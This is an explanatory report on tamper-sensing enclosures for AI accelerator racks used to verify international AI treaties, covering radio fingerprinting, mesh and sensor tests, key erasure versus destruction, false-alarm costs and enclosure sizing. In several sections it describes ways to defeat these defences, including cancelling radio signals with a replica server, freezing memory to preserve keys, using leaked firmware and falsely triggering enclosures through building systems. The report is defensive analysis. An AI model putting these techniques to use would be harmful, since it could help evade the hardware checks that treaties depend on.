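A radio system can monitor the space inside an enclosure instead of its walls. A signal sent into a metal box bounces around inside, so copies of it reach the receiving antenna by many paths of different lengths. The copies reinforce one another at some frequencies and cancel at others, so a plot of signal strength against frequency is a fingerprint of the box and everything in it. An object that enters the box blocks some paths and creates new ones, which changes the fingerprint.

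Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, tested how small an object this method can detect. They mounted medical needles on a robot that could position them to a hundredth of a millimetre and lower them through holes already drilled in the lid of a case. Two antennas inside were connected to a laboratory instrument, which measured the signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz. For each frequency they compared the strength *a* in a reference measurement with the current strength *b*:

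deviation = 1 − 2*ab* ÷ (*a*² + *b*²)

The deviation is 0 if nothing has changed and 0.2 if the signal has halved or doubled. The system averages it over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

The first tests used an empty aluminium box, 60 by 31 by 11 cm, in which signals echo for a long time. The system could detect a needle only 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside, and thicker or deeper needles were easier to detect. The method worked very poorly close to the wall, where the radio field is weak within about a quarter of a wavelength of the metal. A 0.3 mm needle made no noticeable difference until it was about 10 mm deep. Adding a computer's main circuit board or a sheet of radio-absorbing material reduced the margin for detection, though with the absorber in place the system could still detect a 0.3 mm needle at every hole when it was 45 mm deep.

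Tampering is much harder to detect in a running computer, because its fans turn and its parts heat up and expand. Staat and colleagues tested a 19-inch Dell rack server, 9 cm high. For ten days, its processors alternated between idling and full load while the robot repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle 40 mm deep. To reduce false alarms, they first took 300 readings of the untouched server and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. With the threshold set so that no normal reading triggered an alarm, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes, depending on when they tested. With radio chips costing less than $5 each instead of the laboratory instrument, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 holes.

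These results apply to the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The robot could reach the interior through 170 holes, but the researchers left almost a third of them out of the long test because the radio signal in those areas was too weak. Protecting these areas would require more antennas. The underside of the main board would probably have been exposed too, because it lay close to the bottom of the case. An attacker would also choose a better tool than a steel needle. Staat and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a plastic rod carrying a wire less than 0.05 mm thick, since radio waves pass through plastic almost undisturbed. However, a real attacker would have to drill into a running machine without disturbing the signal, while the robot used ready-made holes.

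The prototype was fairly slow. It averaged ten readings at a time, which took 2.5 seconds with the laboratory instrument and 7 seconds with the cheap radios, though Staat and colleagues had not tried to optimise the speed. The radio also needs a battery, because the system has to treat any loss of power as tampering. The Chaos Communication Congress talk *Enclosure-PUF* (2018) had presented a version with no circuit to detect attacks or delete data. Instead, the radio fingerprint of an ordinary computer protected its secrets directly. Staat and colleagues agree that this is possible in principle, but say that someone would first have to work out how much unpredictable information the fingerprint contains.

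Radio sensing has two practical advantages for AI hardware. An operator can add it to an existing machine by installing a few antennas, and can keep using it after a legitimate repair by closing the case and recording a new reference. A mesh can't be reused once someone has cut it open. The verifier would still want to be present when the operator records the new reference, because otherwise it could be taken from an altered machine.

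### An attacker with a replica

Staat and colleagues assumed that the pattern of echoes in a real machine is too complicated for an attacker to predict. That may hold for a thief, but a state can buy another server of the same model, put the same antennas in it and measure how a needle changes the echoes. It could then transmit a signal that cancels the needle's effect while its engineers insert one into the target server.

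*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues, 2025) addresses this attacker by adding a reconfigurable surface to the inside of a desktop computer. The surface is a circuit board with 64 small reflectors, each of which can be switched between two ways of reflecting a radio wave, so it has 2^64 possible settings (about 18 billion billion). The system records a reference for each setting it plans to use and chooses among them in secret, so the attacker no longer knows which signal to cancel.

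In the test, a 0.3 mm needle was inserted 20 mm deep at 250 positions. Without the changing surface, the cancelling signal brought the readings close to normal and would probably have hidden the needle. With the changing surface, the attacker had to use an average of the signals for many settings. This attack hid fewer than 10% of the insertions at the frequencies where the surface had the most influence. The researchers computed the attack from recorded measurements and gave the attacker perfect knowledge of the needle's effect and a direct path into the receiver. A real attacker would have neither, which makes the result more encouraging. But the security depends on keeping the settings secret, so the electronics that choose them would have to be inside the enclosure, whereas in the experiment they were outside.

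The surface also helped the system work in a narrower radio band. The original system used 7 GHz of bandwidth, which could conflict with rules on the use of radio frequencies. With only 20 MHz, at one of the better frequencies, it missed 77% of needles, whereas it had missed none with the wide band. A running fan caused further errors. When the researchers set the threshold with the fan off and then switched it on, 83% of normal readings caused false alarms. When they raised the threshold to allow for the fan, the system missed 77% of the needles. After they tuned the surface to minimise the fan's influence, it missed about 23% and gave no false alarms. They have not yet shown that one surface can be tuned for the fan and vary unpredictably at the same time.

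Shaygan Tabar and colleagues suggest that a distant party could send a random setting as a challenge and check the machine's radio response. This would let a verifier abroad test the enclosure between inspections without relying on the enclosure's own report that it has not been tampered with. It would work only if the prover could not predict the responses, which nobody has established.

A rack cabinet of the size given earlier has about 40 times the volume of the desktop case, which was about 38 litres. A needle disturbs a smaller share of the signal in a larger space. A rack is also full of metal trays that block radio waves, so a pair of antennas in the cabinet would detect little of what happens inside a server. Each tray would probably need its own antennas, and the rack would then resemble 18 protected servers in a shared cabinet.

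### Light, cold, radiation and voltage

A mesh or a radio would not detect some attacks, and others begin after the attacker has found a way through the wall, so designers add simpler sensors. A light sensor in a dark, sealed box responds as soon as someone lets light in. It costs very little, but an attacker who knows about it can work in the dark or use light at a wavelength it does not detect.

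Temperature sensors guard against freezing. An alarm normally cuts the power to the memory that holds the keys, but Anderson notes that some kinds of memory keep their contents without power for several seconds below about −20 °C, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. An attacker could freeze the device, cut through the mesh and move the memory chips to another machine before the keys are lost. Radiation sensors detect a related attack, in which ionising radiation burns the contents into the memory so that they survive erasure. Voltage sensors detect brief glitches that can make a chip skip a security check. Petrie and Aarne would also measure how fast the temperature changes, and would spread sensors around the enclosure so that several could trigger the response independently, leaving no single alarm wire for an attacker to cut.

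Voltage and temperature sensors can run on a small battery. Voltage sensors have to react within a tiny fraction of a second, but temperature sensors can be slower because a machine takes much longer to freeze. A bigger enclosure has room for more sensors, but its normal conditions also vary more. For example, an accelerator can go from idle to full load in moments, and a nearby temperature sensor has to distinguish the resulting heat from an attack.

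False alarms are a problem for every method here, because a more sensitive threshold catches more attacks but also more harmless events. A false alarm that destroys a bank's HSM is a nuisance, but one in an AI data centre could disable millions of dollars' worth of accelerators or force a state to explain the alarm to its treaty partners. Staat and colleagues saw no false alarms on one server in ten days, but they chose the threshold to fit those same ten days. A site with 4,000 servers accumulates that much operating time in about four minutes. Anyone planning to connect such a sensor to an irreversible response would first need to run it on many machines for months.

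### What Level 4 certifies

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for devices that handle cryptographic keys. Government-licensed laboratories test each product and certify it at one of four levels, of which Level 4 is the highest. Devices at Levels 3 and 4 must detect physical attacks and erase their keys. Most existing certificates are under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3.

The levels are a rough guide to how well a device is built. Anderson describes a huge gap between Levels 3 and 4, and says experts often find Level 3 devices easy to attack. Staat and colleagues report that Amazon's cloud HSM has a Level 3 certificate and that its public documentation describes a hard metal case with a removable cover and a tamper switch. But Immler and colleagues found that HP's module, with its coarse 1 mm mesh, had certificates at both levels. The only apparent difference was that the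 Level 4 version also erased its keys outside a certain temperature range. These findings are compatible because a manufacturer can build a Level 3 product that exceeds the minimum, but they mean a verifier should examine an enclosure's design as well as its certificate.

The strongest evidence for Level 4 is the record of the IBM 4758, the first commercial product to reach it. IBM designed it to withstand "funded organisations", the top category in its own classification of attackers, which have teams of specialists and the best analytical tools. Anderson and a group of students tried hard to break it between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way through the hardware. However, Anderson and Mike Bond found a weakness in its software that let a programmer send the device a series of permitted commands and make it leak PINs or keys, while the mesh stayed intact.

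A Level 4 certificate is not enough to show that an enclosure would be suitable for a treaty. It shows that a laboratory tested the product against a published list of requirements, but not how the product would fare against a state. The standard is about protecting keys, so a device can pass by erasing them and leaving the rest of the hardware usable. The certificate also does not show what an attack would cost on the thousandth unit. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find the cost per device hard to estimate. Manufacturers also publish little about their designs, which makes independent checking hard.

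### What is on the market

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with a Level 4 certificate, all from IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. IBM's are cryptographic coprocessors on plug-in cards. One of them, the 4767, has a mesh with voltage and temperature sensors. IBM's cards are well proven, but they perform cryptographic operations for banks and give off far less heat than an AI accelerator. An NVIDIA B200 can produce up to 1,200 watts of heat, which its enclosure has to let out.

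Private Machines comes closer to protecting a whole computer. According to *Private Machines*, a page on the website of its software partner HashiCorp, the company's ENFORCER SRX1 is the first cloud-ready server with a Level 4 certificate. The certificate may cover only part of the server, because CybersecTools' directory entry *Private Machines ENFORCER SRX1* attributes it to the computing blades inside. The entry also describes certification as "ongoing". A protected blade is still a big step up from a plug-in card, and it is about the size of the server trays in an AI rack.

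The start-up TamperSec develops enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a hiring notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that its product prevents nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips, and so protects model weights and any governance mechanisms on the chip. The notice mentions sensor layers and conductive traces, which suggests some form of mesh. TamperSec does not appear to have published a product specification or any test results, so there is no way yet to compare its enclosures with IBM's.

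Another group is designing open, tamper-proof hardware that would check how it is used and disable itself if the use broke a rule. According to its entry in the PL Network directory, the group has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, but the entry doesn't include their sizes.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated tamper sensing around a full AI rack. The published needle tests used only a desktop computer and a single server with processors from the 2000s. The drilling tests used a cover smaller than a sheet of A4 paper. None of these tests involved a liquid-cooled machine or one with dozens of accelerators, and in each test the researchers who had built the sensor also carried out the attacks.

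## What should happen when tampering is detected?

If the sensors in a rack enclosure detect what looks like drilling, the enclosure could stop reporting, which would prompt an inspection, or it could destroy the 72 accelerators inside. A harsher response leaves the attacker with less, but it also does more damage if the sensors actually detected a loose fan. The right choice depends mostly on what the state has promised.

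### Missed signals and erased keys

The mildest response is to tell the verifier. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any accelerator that misses one. The prover controls the cables and could block an alarm message, but blocking an "all OK" signal would itself prompt an investigation. Each signal would need a signature and a counter that only goes up, or the prover could record old signals and replay them while tampering with the accelerator.

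Machines also stop responding for innocent reasons, such as a power cut. The third flexHEG report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), proposes that devices log every time they turn on or off, so that the owner has to explain the gaps at the next inspection.

An attacker who copies the signing key can forge "all OK" signals indefinitely, so the enclosure should also erase its keys. In the flexHEG design, tampering wipes the secrets on both the accelerator and the guarantee processor, including the key that signs claims about the work done. The hardware can still compute, but it can no longer produce verifiable claims. The state's signed claims then cover less than its full computing capacity, and it has to explain the shortfall.

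Erasure also protects the owner. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for facilities that hold valuable AI models, lists erasure as a possible response to tampering. The standard extends tamper protection beyond the root of trust to the computing cores, because sensitive data must be unencrypted while the accelerator processes it.

After a rack's keys are erased, the verifier has to examine the rack before anyone installs new ones. Otherwise, a rack that the intruder had modified would pass verification with the new keys.

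If the key comes from a PUF cover, losing it is harder to undo than an ordinary erasure, because nobody can restore the cover exactly. The owner would need a new cover, and the verifier would have to agree to accept its new key.

### One leaked copy

Losing a signing key does not stop an accelerator from working. To disable the accelerator as well, a designer could use the PUF's key to encrypt something the accelerator needs, such as its firmware. The accelerator would then be unable to start if its enclosure were damaged.

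This might be enough against a smuggler, but Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated attacker needs to obtain the firmware only once, perhaps from a rogue employee of the manufacturer. Every accelerator of the same model can run the same firmware. If a state paid a hypothetical $10 million for a copy and used it on 100,000 accelerators, the cost would be $100 each. Secure boot would accept the leaked copy because it carries the manufacturer's signature, and the state would not install an update that blocked it.

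If the enclosure is added to existing machines, the state may not need a leak, because it could have saved the firmware before the enclosure was closed. Petrie and Aarne also consider encrypting the settings that tune each accelerator. These settings could differ from chip to chip, but an attacker with the tuning procedure could work them out for each one. Petrie and colleagues suggest wiping the start-up code as a makeshift way to disable early systems, but the state could restore those systems if it were able to write the code back.

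### Permanent disablement

To deny a state the use of the hardware, the enclosure has to damage the accelerators beyond repair. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this. The first uses stored electrical energy to damage critical parts of the chip. They consider it a good option for retrofitting because it needs no change to the main chip. The second uses one-time memory cells spread through the chip, and the chip stops working if the cells' contents change. They rate this as highly effective, but the chip's designers have to build it in, so it can't be added to existing accelerators. The third, which is more experimental, destroys parts of the chip with heat.

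A treaty's members would want evidence that the mechanism works, but a full test destroys the chips it is meant to protect. Aarne and Petrie propose extensively testing a small random sample of finished devices, for example one in a thousand, including checking whether they disable themselves when someone tampers with them. For a fleet of 1,389 racks, that would mean testing one or two. If the mechanism were faulty in 5% of the racks, testers would need to try about 58 to have a 95% chance of finding a faulty one. At $4 million a rack, that would cost over $230 million. It would be much cheaper to test most enclosures with scrap chips inside and save working accelerators for a few final trials.

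### Promises about the past and the future

Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for claims about past use, which need protection only against covert cheating. If an inspector finds a hole in an enclosure, the verifier stops trusting the reports that rack has produced since it last passed inspection. The state has then failed to prove its compliance, and its treaty partners can act on that failure, so no penalty needs to be built into the hardware.

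Other studies of verification take a similar view but attach conditions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats tamper-evident hardware as the minimum and calls for random inspections unless the hardware is tamper-proof. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident measures, including seals and video surveillance, as highly feasible within one to five years. It adds that these measures need some form of enforcement because they do not prevent tampering.

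Evidence can also come too late. Suppose a state opens 29 racks the day after an inspection, which gives it slightly more accelerators than DeepSeek used for V3. A training run as long as V3's would take 56 days. If the inspectors return after six months, they will find the holes about four months after the model is finished. But if the enclosures erase their keys and the "all OK" signals stop, the other members will know on the first day that something is wrong and have almost eight weeks to respond. Erasure is therefore very useful even when evidence would be enough in principle.

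Tampering requires a different response when the devices enforce a promise about the future. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner locks its devices to a set of rules for a fixed period and cannot unlock them early. For example, a government might commit its accelerators to block any training run above an agreed limit until 2030. If it expels the inspectors in 2028 and opens the racks, tamper evidence no longer helps, and neither does erasing the keys, because the accelerators can do arithmetic without a signing key. The enclosure has to permanently disable the accelerators before the government's engineers can disconnect the monitoring, even if they cut the power first.

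Even then, the promise covers only the accelerators inside the enclosures. Aarne and Petrie note that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave such an agreement by producing unprotected ones. Because the departure would be gradual, other members would at least have time to react.

Whether a treaty should include enforceable promises at all is less clear. Aarne and Petrie compare agreements based on verification with agreements in which the hardware enforces the rules, using a simple model of two rival blocs. Each bloc weighs the benefit of breaking the agreement first against the risk that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe. They conclude that both could have reason to stay if victory is worth about 1.5 times the present balance of power, the first to leave has at most a 75% chance of winning, and the race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. If defeat and catastrophe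 both count as zero, the value of leaving at those figures is:

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

Staying is worth 1, so the choice is nearly even. If leaving first gave only a 60% chance of winning, its value would fall to 0.81, so the size of the head start matters a great deal.

Aarne and Petrie think enforcement could increase a violator's head start. If one bloc secretly finds a way around the rules, the other bloc's accelerators are still restricted when it discovers the breach, and it has to work out how to free them. If the agreement relied on verification alone, the second bloc could respond immediately. They therefore expect verification alone to be more stable in most cases. The exception is when a few hours outside the rules could be decisive, which they did not consider particularly plausible in April 2025.

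This argument favours key erasure over destruction for a treaty like the one in the opening example, which caps training runs and relies on reported totals. Destruction makes more sense if the members particularly want to prevent one of them from suddenly leaving the treaty and keeping its hardware.

### The cost of false alarms

Consider an operator with 100,000 accelerators in racks of 72, or about 1,389 racks. Assume that each rack has one false alarm per 100 years of operation. This rate is only an assumption, because nobody has published measurements from enclosures around AI racks. The fleet would then have about 14 false alarms a year:

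1,389 racks × 0.01 alarms per rack per year ≈ 14 alarms per year

If a rack costs $4 million and each alarm destroys one, 14 alarms a year would cost the operator about $56 million. If each alarm only erases keys, the operator would need 14 service visits a year instead. Even if each visit took a rack out of use for a week, the fleet would lose about 0.02% of its annual capacity.

The loss from destruction is proportional to the alarm rate:

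| Assumed rate of false alarms | Alarms per year | Annual loss if each destroys a rack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10 rack-years | 139 | $556 million |
| 1 per 100 rack-years | 14 | $56 million |
| 1 per 1,000 rack-years | 1.4 | $5.6 million |

At the middle rate, the operator loses 1% of its racks each year, or about 5% over five years. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if there were high-level support. Destroying racks at this rate could therefore use up the entire increase tolerated under regulation, even before counting the cost of the enclosures.

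Even with no false alarms, testers would also need about 300 rack-years of operation to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate was below one per 100 rack-years. They could do this by running 300 racks for a year with the destructive part disconnected.

The worst case could also be far worse than the average, because false alarms may not be independent. If the cooling failed in a hall with 200 racks, all of them could leave their normal temperature range within minutes. Enclosures that treated this as an attack would destroy $800 million of hardware.

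A designer could require two different sensors to trigger before the enclosure destroys anything. This would prevent many false alarms, but an attacker would then only have to stop one of the two sensors from triggering. Petrie and Aarne favour a range of independent triggers, which would cause more false alarms. If ten sensors can each set off the response and each gives a false alarm once per 1,000 rack-years, the rack has one per 100 rack-years. A compromise is to let any sensor erase the keys, which is easy to recover from, and to require stronger evidence before destroying the accelerators.

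False alarms can also help a state hide cheating. If a fleet normally has 14 false alarms a year, 20 would not be very unusual, so the state could open six racks to practise on and blame faulty sensors. The verifier would therefore have to examine the enclosure after every alarm. Aarne and Petrie also want proof that failed devices have been discarded, for example by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. Otherwise, accelerators reported as ruined could be used in a secret data centre.

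### The fear of a remote trigger

A state that accepts self-destructing enclosures has to worry that a rival will set them off. In 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 accelerators had back doors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. NVIDIA denied that they did, and in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* it argues that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read messages and soon proved to have serious flaws, which researchers discovered. The risk NVIDIA describes is real, although the company has a commercial interest in reassuring foreign buyers.

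It objects mainly to switches that someone else controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise describes the main obstacle to remote disablement as political, because many states will not accept that kind of leverage over them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, cannot switch off a member's nuclear facilities.

A remote off-switch for AI chips would probably use the expiring licences described earlier, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip at an unknown location (Petrie, 2025). The chips' owner would then depend on whoever issues the licences. If someone destroyed all the issuing keys, every chip would stop permanently, and a broken communication link could stop chips temporarily. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes keeping backup keys in several places, issuing licences that last for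 days, and requiring several parties to approve each licence.

A tamper response does not need any of this, because it can act on readings from its own sensors. Petrie and colleagues propose making detection and response fully self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. The enclosure could still report "all OK" through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction.

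This is a good answer to the fear of an official kill switch, but it does not prove that there is no hidden one. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could plant a back door triggered by a particular signal or by a timer, which needs no connection. Aarne and Petrie add that deliberate weaknesses may be harder to spot in physical defences than in cryptography, where two American encryption standards have long been under suspicion. Examining random samples would not rule out a back door either, because even if it is in the design, and so in every sample, the examiners still have to recognise it.

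A rival might not need a back door to destroy the racks, because the sensors have to respond to outside conditions. It could hack the controls of a data centre's cooling or power supply and try to create conditions that the enclosures treat as an attack. This could work even if the mechanism were self-contained and had no hidden flaws. Designers would have to show that no failure of the building's systems could trigger the destructive response, which would be difficult if the same sensors had to detect an attacker who freezes the hardware or tampers with its power.

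Rival blocs could also each build one of two nested enclosures, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, so that neither has to trust the other's work. This helps with detecting tampering, but makes it hard to decide how the enclosures should trigger destruction of the accelerators. If either enclosure can do it alone, each bloc has to worry that the other's will. If the accelerators are destroyed only when both enclosures detect tampering, an attacker needs to defeat just one, and the bloc that owns the racks already knows how its own enclosure works.

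A rival could do much less damage by triggering the enclosures if they can only erase keys. Triggering every enclosure in the example fleet would force the owner to arrange 1,389 service visits and leave the verifier without reliable reports until the visits were finished. With destructive enclosures, the owner would lose about $5.6 billion in hardware and all of its computing capacity.

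## How large should the enclosure be?

The sensors described so far don't require a particular enclosure size, although they get harder to apply as the surface grows. The right size depends more on which data links would cross its boundary and who is willing to help build the enclosure. A larger enclosure also has more parts that can fail and exposes more accelerators if it is breached.

The table compares six boundaries, using NVIDIA hardware as the example. PCIe is the standard connection between an accelerator and the rest of its server, including the network card. The areas are estimates from typical dimensions.

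| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Data links that cross it | Surface to protect | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 1 | NVLink and PCIe | Tens of cm² | Chip designer, chip factory and packaging plant |
| Accelerator board | 1 or 2 | NVLink and PCIe | Up to about 0.1 m² | Board maker and cooling supplier |
| Server | 4 (NVL72) or 8 (H100) | Network, storage and management cables, plus NVLink in an NVL72 | 1–2 m² | Server maker, or the operator and an enclosure maker |
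| Rack or pod | 72 in one NVL72 rack, 576 in eight | Network, storage and management cables | 9 m² for one rack, 68 m² for eight | Operator and enclosure maker |
| Shipping container | 72 to several hundred | A few outside network links | About 135 m² for a 40-foot container | Operator, container builder and engineers from both sides |
| Whole building | 10,000 to over 100,000 | Links to the internet and other sites | Thousands of m² | Operator, guards and inspectors |

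The H100's memory sits beside the processor in the same package, so a boundary around the package keeps the traffic between them inside. If the boundary surrounded only the processor, the memory connections would cross it too.

The best enclosure size has changed with the hardware. A typical H100 server holds eight accelerators connected by NVLink inside the case, so a server-sized enclosure suits it. In the newer NVL72, NVLink also runs between servers, so some of the machine's fastest links would run outside a server-sized enclosure.

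Putting more racks in one enclosure saves little wall area per accelerator. A one-rack enclosure has about 0.13 m² of surface per accelerator, and an eight-rack enclosure has about 0.12 m². The eight-rack figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), which presents a design for a sheet-metal room around a group of racks.

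### Encrypting what leaves the enclosure

Outside the enclosure, data travels over cables that the prover controls. Suppose a treaty limits a training run to 256 accelerators, and each accelerator is designed not to work in a larger group. If the data on the cables is unencrypted, the prover's engineers could connect eight permitted groups and train on 2,048 accelerators. Encryption prevents this if each accelerator shares its keys only with approved partners, because other accelerators cannot decrypt the data. It also lets an accelerator detect whether someone altered the data in transit.

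Petrie and Aarne estimate the overhead of this on an H100. They assume it uses AES-GCM, a common method that encrypts data and detects changes to it. AES-GCM uses the key and a counter to produce a stream of secret bits, then combines the stream with the data. The stream does not depend on the data, so dedicated hardware can prepare it in advance and add almost no delay.

With a 256-bit key, AES processes the data in 14 rounds of about four operations each, or roughly 50 operations per byte. The check for alterations takes about half as much work again, for a total of about 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so:

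share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic to encrypt | Rate | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between processor and memory | 3 TB/s | 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

(The formula that Petrie and Aarne print for PCIe repeats the memory rate by mistake, but their answer of 0.5% is right for 128 GB/s.)

These percentages are order-of-magnitude estimates of the energy and space that encryption hardware would need. The H100 reaches its peak rate only when multiplying matrices, and AES is a different kind of calculation. Purpose-built circuits might be more efficient.

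Even so, the capacity lost to encryption varies widely with the choice of boundary. A boundary around the processor alone is crossed by all three kinds of link, and encrypting them loses about 15%. NVLink and PCIe cross a boundary around the package or board, and the loss is about 4%. With a boundary around an NVL72-style rack, only traffic to the wider network needs encryption, and the loss is at most about 0.5%. At a site with 16,000 H100s, losing 4% is equivalent to losing about 620 accelerators, and losing 0.5% is equivalent to losing about 80.

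Rack-level encryption is also easier to obtain. Modern network cards already contain encryption hardware and handle up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second. The H100 can encrypt its PCIe traffic, with some added delay, but NVIDIA would have to build NVLink encryption into the chip.

Switches are also a problem for small boundaries. Some switches do arithmetic on the data passing through them, such as adding up results from many accelerators, which they cannot do if the data is encrypted. Petrie and Aarne conclude that such switches would need their own keys and guarantee processor. The designer would then have to protect the switches as well as the chips. A rack enclosure already contains the NVLink switches.

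This advantage is shrinking on new machines. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the CES trade show in 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors, including NVLink. Buyers of that rack can therefore have encrypted links between chips without giving up NVLink. But a verifier who relied on this encryption would have to trust NVIDIA's chips and keys, and it doesn't protect the H100s and older racks already in use.

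### Why the pod fits the work

An accelerator spends most of its time multiplying matrices, whether it is helping to train a forbidden model or doing permitted work. The verifier learns much more from how data moves among many accelerators, which is part of the case Harack and colleagues make for the pod. Even medium-sized models need more than one chip to train or to run quickly, so a single chip handles only a fragment of a training step or of an exchange with a user.

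One proposal is to pass all of a pod's outside traffic through a gateway machine that records cryptographic commitments to it. Doing the same for every link inside the pod would be impractical because of the volume of traffic. The proposal also includes a gap of at least a few feet between the pod and other equipment, to make it harder for hidden devices nearby to pick up the pod's signals.

A pod that answers users' questions needs surprisingly little outside bandwidth. Cankaya and colleagues assume that an accelerator of the H100's generation generates 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, and that each leaves the data centre in a wrapper of about 200 bytes. For 576 accelerators, that comes to:

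576 × 2,000 × 200 bytes ≈ 230 MB per second

This is less than 2 gigabits per second, in line with MIRI's estimate of single-digit gigabits. The NVLink connections of a single H100 can carry almost 4,000 times as much. A boundary around the pod therefore keeps the high-bandwidth traffic inside and crosses a link that is easy to monitor.

Operators often split inference between two pods, using one to process users' prompts and the other to generate the answers, and the two exchange large amounts of intermediate data. MIRI suggests that an operator could do both jobs in one pod, because a modern rack has enough memory for more than two copies of even the largest models.

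Training is harder to fit inside a pod. When a run spans several pods, the pods must repeatedly combine their updates to the model. MIRI estimates that each pod would need hundreds of fast optical transceivers at its boundary, costing a single-digit percentage of the price of the servers. A cheater could train with much less bandwidth than an honest operator would want by accepting a somewhat worse model for the same computation, so a verifier can't rule out training just because a pod has little outside traffic.

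The size of the boundary also limits how much work the prover can do without sending anything across it. DeepSeek's V3 run took 2,048 accelerators 56 days, or about 115,000 accelerator-days. If the same work could run on any number of similar accelerators without loss, it would take:

- 39 years in a server with 8 accelerators
- 4.4 years in a rack with 72
- 200 days in a pod with 576
- about a week in a building with 16,000

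Newer accelerators and better training methods would shorten all of these times. If the verifier watches only the boundary, a secret run of this size would be very slow on a single rack, but with a pod of eight racks the prover might finish it between two annual inspections. For larger pods, the verifier would also want a guarantee processor inside, or some other check on what the accelerators are doing.

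MIRI chose eight racks for its example because NVIDIA sells that number as a standard unit. It describes the choice between racks and pods as a question of cost. Smaller perimeters leave less hardware free to communicate unobserved, but the operator has to buy more of them. The design has doors for maintenance, and its walls are mainly meant to block hidden radio and sound signals. It relies on guards, cameras and unannounced inspections to stop people from tampering with the hardware.

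### The building as an enclosure

Petrie and Aarne mention the whole data centre as the extreme case of a secure enclosure. A building is the easiest boundary to set up because data centres already have walls, guards and cameras. Harack and colleagues would add automated sensors, such as infrared cameras, radar and accelerometers, that could detect tampering without revealing what the chips are computing. The verifier would send many inspectors at the beginning and send them back later for random checks, or when the operator wanted to change the hardware.

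Few data links leave a building compared with the number inside it, so a verifier can watch every link that leaves. Cankaya and colleagues want their network taps to work at sites with 100,000 accelerators or more, where a typical outside link carries 100 gigabits per second. They expect operators would need many gateway devices, perhaps one for each large pod.

This boundary is weak because the prover can do so much behind it. Taps at the edge of the building are meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving unnoticed, but they do not directly stop the run itself. A hidden cable would bypass the taps, and a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, in less than six seconds. Over a hidden channel that carried only 5 kilobits per second, the same model would take more than three years, which is why MIRI thinks a verifier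 can tolerate very slow leaks.

Someone could also tunnel under a building's floor. MIRI would put a plate of tempered glass beneath each rack, so that anyone drilling up from below would shatter it.

Rack enclosures can add a second layer of shielding inside the building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires shielded racks for the most sensitive systems, even when the facility has shielding. These racks must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. MIRI thinks this requirement would be hard for AI racks to meet because of their airflow, power cables and many optical links, and it accepts weaker shielding combined with jamming.

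### A data centre in a shipping container

Armed forces may refuse to tell a rival where their computers are, since the rival could then attack them. For this case, Harack and colleagues propose a containerised data centre, which holds one or more pods inside a standard shipping container. The container's shell, or a layer within it, would be the security boundary.

Engineers from both sides would first examine the hardware together in a shared facility and close the container. The prover could then take it anywhere. The container would keep sending evidence that nobody had opened it and that its work complied with the treaty. These messages would travel through the prover's network, which would disguise where they came from. If the container stopped sending messages for longer than the treaty allowed, the prover would have to bring it back for inspection.

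The sensor data offered as evidence could reveal the container's location. Harack and colleagues imagine a verifier that causes a minor earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and then looks for it in the data. Seismic waves travel through rock at roughly 6 km per second, so if the sensors register a tremor 50 seconds after it began, the container is about 300 km from the source. A few tremors from different places would be enough to locate it.

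Harack and colleagues suggest shielding the container, blurring the timing of events and using less precise sensors. Rounding timestamps to the nearest second would make the distance in this example uncertain by about 3 km either way, and rounding them to the nearest minute would make it uncertain by about 180 km. The raw readings could also stay inside a privacy-preserving system whose code the prover had examined. But even a bare "all OK" signal might not be safe, because a tremor strong enough to set off the tamper sensors would stop the signal, and the verifier would then know when the tremor had arrived.

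The container also needs better tamper protection than the other options, because inspectors cannot visit it without notice and the verifier has no guards or cameras around it. Satellites are unlikely to help either. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The prover's specialists could therefore work on the container for months in a place the verifier has never seen.

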